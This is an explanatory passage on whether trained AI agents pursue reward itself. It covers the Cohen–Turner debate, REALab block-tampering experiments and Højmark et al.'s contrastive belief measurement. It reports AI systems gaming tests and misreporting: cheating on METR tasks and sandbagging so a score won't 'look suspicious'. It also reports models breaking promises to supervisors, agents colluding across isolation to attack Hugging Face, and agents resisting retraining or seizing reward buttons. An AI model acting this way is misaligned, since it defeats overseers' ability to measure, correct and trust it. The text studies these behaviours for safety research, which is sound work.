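Cohen conceded that earlier discussions of alignment had wrongly assumed that a reinforcement learner would consider only the proximal hypothesis, on which its goal is the physical signal. He agreed with Turner and Pope that this is unlikely. But he thought they wrongly inferred that because an agent will probably consider the distal hypothesis, it will consider nothing else.

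Cohen's equivalence, however, depends on the condition he stated, that reward measures success. Suppose one of the games has a glitch that gives a character points forever while it is stuck in a wall. An agent whose goal is points stays in the wall, but one that uses points as evidence of what the game's makers meant by winning may decide that the counter is broken and climb out. The two agents might have played identically and tested the same ideas until they reached the glitch, where they would disagree about whether reward measures success.

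Another question is which signal the agent has learned to follow. In the REINFORCE update above, the network doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it has to learn about a new game from something it can see, such as a score on the screen. Cohen accepts this and says that an agent convinced it should maximize the score would try to interfere with its view of the score. That agent would still tamper, but it would be pursuing an observation that accompanied its reward, and it might ignore the number the training program uses.

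### What "advanced" has to mean

Cohen's simplest argument is that an agent that isn't trying to maximize reward is unlikely to do so far better than any person. Whether this is right depends on what makes an agent advanced. If an advanced agent is one that collects as much reward as possible on every task, including tasks where the reward doesn't match the job, Cohen is nearly right by definition. The agent that climbs out of the wall gets a lower score, so it is less advanced by this standard, even if it understands the game equally well. The Legg-Hutter measure favors reward-seekers for the same reason.

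But Cohen's argument for catastrophe depends on agents being advanced in another sense, namely that they could take over the world if they tried. An agent that wants clean rooms could be capable of that too. It would have to understand cameras, computers and the people who run them, but it could understand how a reward reaches a computer without wanting the reward.

A commenter on Cohen's essay raised this difficulty about his first assumption, that the agent will form hypotheses at least as well as people do. The commenter wrote that the agent may well hypothesize that tampering would bring reward, but that its goals determine what it does with that hypothesis. Cohen replied that the assumption is that the agent "will do" this, not that it will be able to, and that the environment it forms hypotheses about includes the way reward is produced. He regretted not making this clearer. The reply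 makes his argument consistent, but it also means the assumption already includes much of what Turner denies.

Training on a very wide range of tasks might still make the two kinds of advancement go together. Turner allows that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, every task could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each specialized skill is strengthened only by its own task. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do what earns reward. The argument from broad training seems to be the best one for Cohen's side, since it explains how an agent could come to aim at reward instead of assuming that it does. It is less clear that this aim would keep guiding behavior on familiar tasks, where the agent already knows what to do.

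The commenter also suggested that an agent might want reward only as a means, chasing high scores because it likes games or is competitive. Cohen thinks this makes no difference. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to get in. Similarly, an agent that pursues reward for some further reason still pursues reward and still satisfies Cohen's first four assumptions.

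The comparison works for the attempt itself, but the further reason affects how far the agent will go. A student who wants good marks in order to become a doctor will study as hard as one who wants marks for their own sake. She has no use for a machine that would print her perfect marks forever and keep her out of medical school. Likewise, an agent that wants reward as a means will secure its reward for a million years only if its real goal requires that. Cohen's argument that the agent would test where its reward comes from may therefore apply to both kinds of agent, while his argument about the competition for energy needs a reward-seeker of the first kind or some other goal that also calls for unlimited resources. (An agent may also seize the channel to stop anyone from changing its goals, as Pope points out.)

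Ngo doubts that the line between wanting something as a means and wanting it for itself is sharp, at least in people. He argues that if everyone agrees that trained agents will come to value reward strongly as a means, that is some reason to think they could come to value it as an end.

### People as a counterexample

Turner bases much of his confidence on the example of human beings. On his account, people learn many of their values, such as caring about dogs, through a kind of reinforcement learning in the brain. Most people don't wirehead, because they don't want to become someone who no longer cares about dogs. His view resembles Garson's reinforcement hedonism.

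The commenter on Cohen's essay gave the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation. The monk has the proximal hypothesis but declines to test it by taking narcotics, because he knows that would shift his goals toward the drug and away from things like seeing other people smile.

Turner acknowledges some evidence for the opposing view. He thinks many people value reward weakly and some value it strongly. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. By his own test, a reward optimizer would make the same choice, so these people would count as reward optimizers at least about pizza. He regards such motives as real but secondary, and he admits he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals.

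Cohen replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners, so their behavior is weak evidence about agents that are. Many people remember being attracted to others before anyone had touched them romantically, so he thinks this attraction must be innate and cannot be a generalization from past rewards. If evolution built many goals directly into the brain, it is unsurprising that people don't pursue reward at all costs. He suspects that people also have instincts against easy sources of reward, which would explain why chewing food and spitting it out seems disgusting and pointless to someone who is already full.

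He also claimed that his opponents' case depends on the belief that people learn all their goals by reinforcement, and complained that the words "innate" and "instinct" never appear in a related post of theirs. The commenter called this a misreading. Besides reinforcement, the post gives a large role to self-supervised learning, in which the brain learns by predicting its own inputs, and it states that the genome hard-codes the circuits that deliver reward.

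The commenter is right that the post leaves room for inborn influences, but this doesn't fully answer Cohen, because an inborn reward circuit is different from an inborn goal. If the genome supplies only the circuits, people still get their goals by learning from reward, which is the view Cohen attacks. His example doesn't refute that view, though, since an inborn circuit could reward a teenager for just looking at someone attractive, long before any touch.

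Christiano reached a conclusion close to Cohen's but did not accuse anyone of a misreading. He finds it hard to explain the fear of death, or the wish for one's children to succeed, by reinforcement learning alone, so he considers the human analogy weak evidence. Byrnes thinks reward has an outsized influence on what people come to want, and he would weaken Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try".

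Cohen considers the analogy with evolution even weaker, because evolution is a slow and crude optimizer and he expects future training algorithms to be much faster at discarding policies that miss out on reward. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what must happen, and both evolution and the monk show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it. They provide much less evidence about how often training would produce such an agent.

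### Models that know how training works

Turner's essay imagines a network that starts out knowing nothing about reward. Developers now usually start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, including text about reinforcement learning. In 2022 Turner noted that he had not analyzed this case. He returned to it in December 2025 in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, where he withdrew one of his arguments. He had argued that an agent, like a person, would form its main goals before it could think about reward. A language model can think about reward from the first step of reinforcement learning, so training could strengthen those thoughts.

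He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the concept of reward, a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always want it, and then behave as it expects a clever AI to. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that a model will not spontaneously become a reward optimizer through ordinary training.

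Models had by then become known for "reward hacking", and many readers took this as evidence against Turner. He replied that the term covers two kinds of behavior. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to do well, such as writing the expected answers to a set of tests directly into a program. In reward optimization, it tries to increase reward for its own sake. He argued that nearly all observed cases were specification gaming. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model toward editing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, by his count.

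One commenter on the 2025 post proposed a middle position. The commenter wrote that models like OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task" and will do strange things to solve it, including things that were never rewarded in training. Their idea of solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what users intend, and it can include tampering with the tests. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but thought that more training of this kind might produce a "fitness-seeker", roughly an agent that aims to do well by whatever standard training selects for. Such an agent could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a reward optimizer. On this view, Turner's distinction is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that cares about passing its tests has a motive to corrupt them even if it doesn't care about reward.

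The two kinds of behavior can also be hard to tell apart. A commenter mentioned a model that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead rewrote the timer to report zero seconds. That looks like an attack on the reward, but another commenter replied that the timer is better seen as an input to the reward function, like a camera, so rewriting it is input tampering.

Others defended the literal version of reward-seeking. One suggested that many people would wirehead if they could do so reliably, and that most avoid drugs because drugs are a bad way of getting reward over a lifetime. This applies Hutter's earlier point about AIXI to human restraint, explaining it without assuming that people care about anything besides reward. Another described obesity as a mild form of wireheading, since modern food is far more rewarding than anything people ate before the 20th century.

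Two posts from 2026 cite Turner's original essay. One extends the concern about reward-seekers to fitness-seekers in general, and the other proposes toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward-seeking.

The difference between wanting a good grade and wanting the reward number may matter little for a model that has finished training, because there is usually no number left to overwrite. But a reply to the 2025 post points out that future systems may keep learning while they work, and would then have a reward signal they might be able to overwrite. Developers who expected a true reward optimizer would need to focus on protecting that signal, and could worry less about whether training had accidentally given the model some other goal.

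## Telling a reward-seeker from other agents by what it does

An agent may try to take over its reward signal even if it doesn't want reward for its own sake. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button, "if only to ensure its values aren't updated in a way it wouldn't endorse". Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop others from changing that goal.

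Suppose two robots each lock their trainer out of the room where he keeps the reward button. One does it because it wants the reward. The other wants clean rooms, and locks him out because it has worked out that he is about to start rewarding it for guarding the door. An observer who saw only the lockout couldn't tell which robot wanted the reward.

What they do with the button is more informative. The first robot sets the signal to its maximum. The second only needs the signal to stop changing it, and under the REINFORCE rule the maximum is a poor choice. Take the robot that bins trash half the time, with a step size of 1. A constant reward of 1 moves its parameter up by 0.5 if it bins the trash and down by 0.5 if it walks past. The two cancel on average, but a run of luck could still carry the robot a long way from its present habits. A constant reward of 0 makes every update zero, so a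 robot that wanted to stay as it is would jam the button off. (Many practical methods first subtract the reward they expected, and then any constant works once they have learned to expect it.)

### Four agents and four tests

At least four kinds of agent could do well in training on the same task. The table lists what each has reason to do once it understands its situation.

| Agent | Faking its inputs | Fixing the signal at its maximum | Resisting retraining | Acting when no reward is at stake |
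|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the signal | Yes, if that raises the reward | Yes | Only if retraining threatens its future reward | Has no reason to do anything |
| Has a goal in the world | Not its own, though it may fake what its overseers see | Only as a means, and another constant may work better | Yes, if it foresees acting on a different goal | Pursues its goal as before |
| Treats reward as evidence | No, if it knows that tampering makes the evidence worthless | No, because the signal would stop carrying information | No, while it is still unsure of its goal | Acts on its best guess about its goal |
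| Has habits that happened to score well | Only if faking earned reward in training | Only if similar actions earned reward in training | Only if resisting earned reward in training | Repeats the habits |

Resistance to retraining can be evidence that an agent is not a reward-seeker. Suppose the trainer starts rewarding guarding instead of cleaning. A robot that wants the reward signal and has no control over it will switch to guarding, while a robot that wants clean rooms has a reason to resist. But once the first robot has rigged its signal, it will fight anyone who tries to repair the reward button. Like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, it will also protect its own code, but so will most agents with long-term goals.

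The test in the last column, which looks like the cleanest, depends on what the agent believes. If a reward-seeker thinks there is a 2% chance that someone is grading its work, and good work would then earn a reward of 1, its expected reward from working is 0.02. It will keep working unless another option has a higher expected reward. An experimenter who removed the grader without convincing the agent that it was gone would still see the agent working diligently.

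Telling the agent that it must choose between the grader and its users can also fail to reveal a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) illustrates this with a few hand-picked transcripts. In one, a model recognized the choice as a test and decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that. A reward-seeker that expects a good grade for not seeking reward will behave like an agent that serves its users.

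### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Aslanides wrote the goal into his program, but *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that learned their behavior. In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* removed that channel and stored the reward in simulated physical objects.

In the main design, the reward is the distance between two blocks along one axis. A program records a reward of 1 by placing the second block one unit from the first block's original position. If the agent has moved the first block five units in the opposite direction, the agent reads a reward of 6. Moving the second block changes the reading only until the program next places it, while moving the first block distorts every later reading.

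The agents worked in a large room where each small apple was worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10, and standing on a sensor opened the door. Kumar and colleagues describe how three kinds of learner behaved, without giving rates:

- An ordinary reinforcement learner went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.
- An imitation learner, which used the blocks to receive the actions of a demonstrator, collected apples and left the blocks alone. It could have jammed them to make the demonstrator easier to copy, but it didn't.
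- A third agent used the blocks to receive advice on the value of each action and tried to maximize that advice one step at a time. It collected apples until it happened to be standing next to a block, then picked the block up and kept carrying it.

The first agent's behavior rules out apples as its goal. It also rules out the possibility that the agent understood the blocks and used the reward as evidence about apples. The agent may have wanted the signal, or it may only have had a habit of carrying blocks, since carrying them had changed the reading far more than any apple could. To find out which, one could move the reward to a different object after training and let the agent see that the blocks no longer affect the reading. An agent that wanted the signal would look for the new object, while one with only a habit would keep carrying blocks.

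The third agent shows that a test can mislead if it covers too few situations. In a room where the apples were far from the blocks, this agent would have looked like one that wanted apples.

Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the agent read. They admit they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working. For example, an agent exploring at random can bump into a block. They recommend comparing both the tampering measure and the task score with those of a baseline agent. This comparison helps detect an incentive to tamper, but that incentive could come from any of several goals.

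### Cheating on capability tests

Current language models provide many more examples of the same ambiguity. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR counted a model as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

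The cheating was common enough to make METR's time horizon estimate unreliable, because the result depended on how METR treated the cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
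| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust estimate. The cheating rules out an agent that reliably aims to do each task within its rules. It also counts against one that treats a score as evidence of what people want, because an explicit ban is better evidence of that than a score obtained by breaking the ban. Three explanations remain: the model is pursuing the score, it is trying to make the tests pass, or it has a habit of exploiting weaknesses, which training rewarded.

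An experimenter could start to separate these explanations for cheating by leaving the tests in place but convincing the model that nobody will record the result. A model that wants the score would then have no reason to cheat, but one that wants the tests to pass still would. A model with a cheating habit would also keep cheating. To distinguish the last two, the experimenter could block the familiar shortcut and see whether the model looks for an entirely new one, which a goal would explain better than a narrow habit.

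METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't reflect the model's character alone. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behavior was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

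### Agents trying to understand their scorer

A month later, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

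The investigators had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined, allowing several reasons for each. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited task solutions or records of other attempts, 66 cited shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 cited helping other agents. The primary motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, though the two were often hard to separate.

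These numbers may be unreliable. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

Still, the transcripts show that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Those agents weren't trying to do the task as its designers intended. They probably weren't treating reward as evidence of what anyone wanted either, since a faked pass on an impossible task couldn't provide such evidence.

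Some agents ran experiments that risked their own scores to gain information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own reward would not do this if it had a real chance of passing. But many of the volunteers believed they had little chance left, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agreed after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If an agent has a 1% chance of passing, volunteering lowers its expected score by only 0.01 of a pass, so even a faint interest in helping others would be enough to make it volunteer.

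Another agent, which still thought it would probably pass, prepared a similar experiment but removed it minutes before submitting its work because it decided the risk to its own task was too high. An agent protecting its score would behave this way, but one case is weak evidence. A better experiment would let agents that expect to pass choose between their own pass and several passes for others. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in some settings, so a habit of cooperating could also explain the volunteers. Offering the same choice to a model without such training would help test that explanation. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

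The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check. The agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. They made their elaborate efforts because of what they believed about the scorer, and would have had no reason to if they had known how it worked.

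### What models write about their graders

The investigators inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which is an uncertain guide. Turner points out that a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think.

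Models can also tailor their actions to a grader without mentioning the grader. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to reveal reward-seeking on two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from the development of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

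Another of their examples, from Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos, shows why the size of the score is also hard to interpret. After gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple reward-seeker with control of its signal would not do this. One that feared losing its reward might, but so might any agent that wanted to avoid getting caught.

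### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model's behavior and written reasoning are both ambiguous, one can change a single belief and check whether its behavior changes. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. To measure it, they train two copies of a model on made-up documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that give each copy an opposite account of the grader's preferences. The documents never describe how AI models respond to those preferences, so the copies can't simply imitate a described response.

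The researchers first tried changing models' beliefs about one party at a time, but the results didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. A model trying to serve its users could likewise take a grader's preference as a sign of what users want.

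The final version therefore sets the grader against another party. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers some behavior and a second party prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse the two. If the first copy shows the behavior at a rate *p* and the second at a rate *q*, the measure is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive result means the model follows the grader. Each term is expressed in log odds, which keeps the comparison meaningful for behavior that is already very common or very rare.

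To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

They then tested o3 checkpoints on a task in which the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the others had learned the reverse.

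| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise less often in the second condition, where OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. This result rules out three other kinds of agent. A model with a fixed goal of honesty would keep the promise in both conditions, a model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks would break it in both, and a model that served OpenAI's leadership would break it more often in the second.

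The result also counts against the explanation that the model treats the grader as evidence of its developers' wishes, because the documents stated those wishes directly and they conflicted with the grader's criteria. That explanation fits the result only if the model doubted the documents about the leadership more than those about the grader. An explanation based on trained habits still fits if the habit is a general one of working out the grader's criteria and meeting them. A model with that habit is already a reward-seeker by the definition Højmark and colleagues use.

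In the promise experiment, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less than it did before reading them, so the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. The late checkpoint's 87% after reading about a grader that rewards finishing was close to its original rate, so nearly all of the gap comes from its response to a grader that rewards honesty.

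Tests of coding style avoid this moral element. Højmark and colleagues used three choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader's influence relative to the other parties grew during training, though the strength of this trend varied between tasks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little or not at all. This stability makes it less likely that later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents.

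Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to game its tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This training seems to have also made the model more attentive to graders in general, since a narrow habit of cheating on tests would not explain why it follows a grader's preference in quotation marks.

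The evidence covers a limited range of models and tasks. The o3 checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so the numbers do not describe the released model. Højmark and colleagues tested mainly coding, where they expected the strongest effect, and they cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favored one party. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of motive than a count of cheating attempts, because changing the models' beliefs about the grader changed their behavior.

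### Reward as an end or as a means

Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers two kinds of reward-seeker, those that want the grader's approval for its own sake and those that want it in order to protect another goal. The second kind raises a milder form of Pope's point, since an agent that fears retraining can either seize the button or earn such good grades that nobody tries to retrain it. In the promise experiment, both kinds would follow the grader.

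An agent that wants approval for its own sake should behave differently from one that wants it as protection if the grader loses its power over the model. One could test this by using the same kind of documents to convince a model that a grader will score its work but that nobody will use the score to train, select or restrict any model. The agent that wants protection would then have no reason to please the grader, while the other would keep trying to. A model that pleases graders out of habit might also continue, so the experiment would be better at identifying the protective motive than at confirming the other.

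Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires a different choice, between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. The late o3 checkpoint never faced that choice in the promise experiment, because it could finish the task by breaking the promise. Turner has since proposed a stricter standard for a positive result. After ordinary training, the system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

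One of Højmark and colleagues' hand-picked transcripts comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint gave an even number. It gave up the task for the reward, as Turner's test requires, but it had no opportunity to change the score directly. A further version could let the model raise the recorded score in a way that it knows the grader would reject. A model that seeks a higher score would do this, while one that seeks the grader's approval would not.
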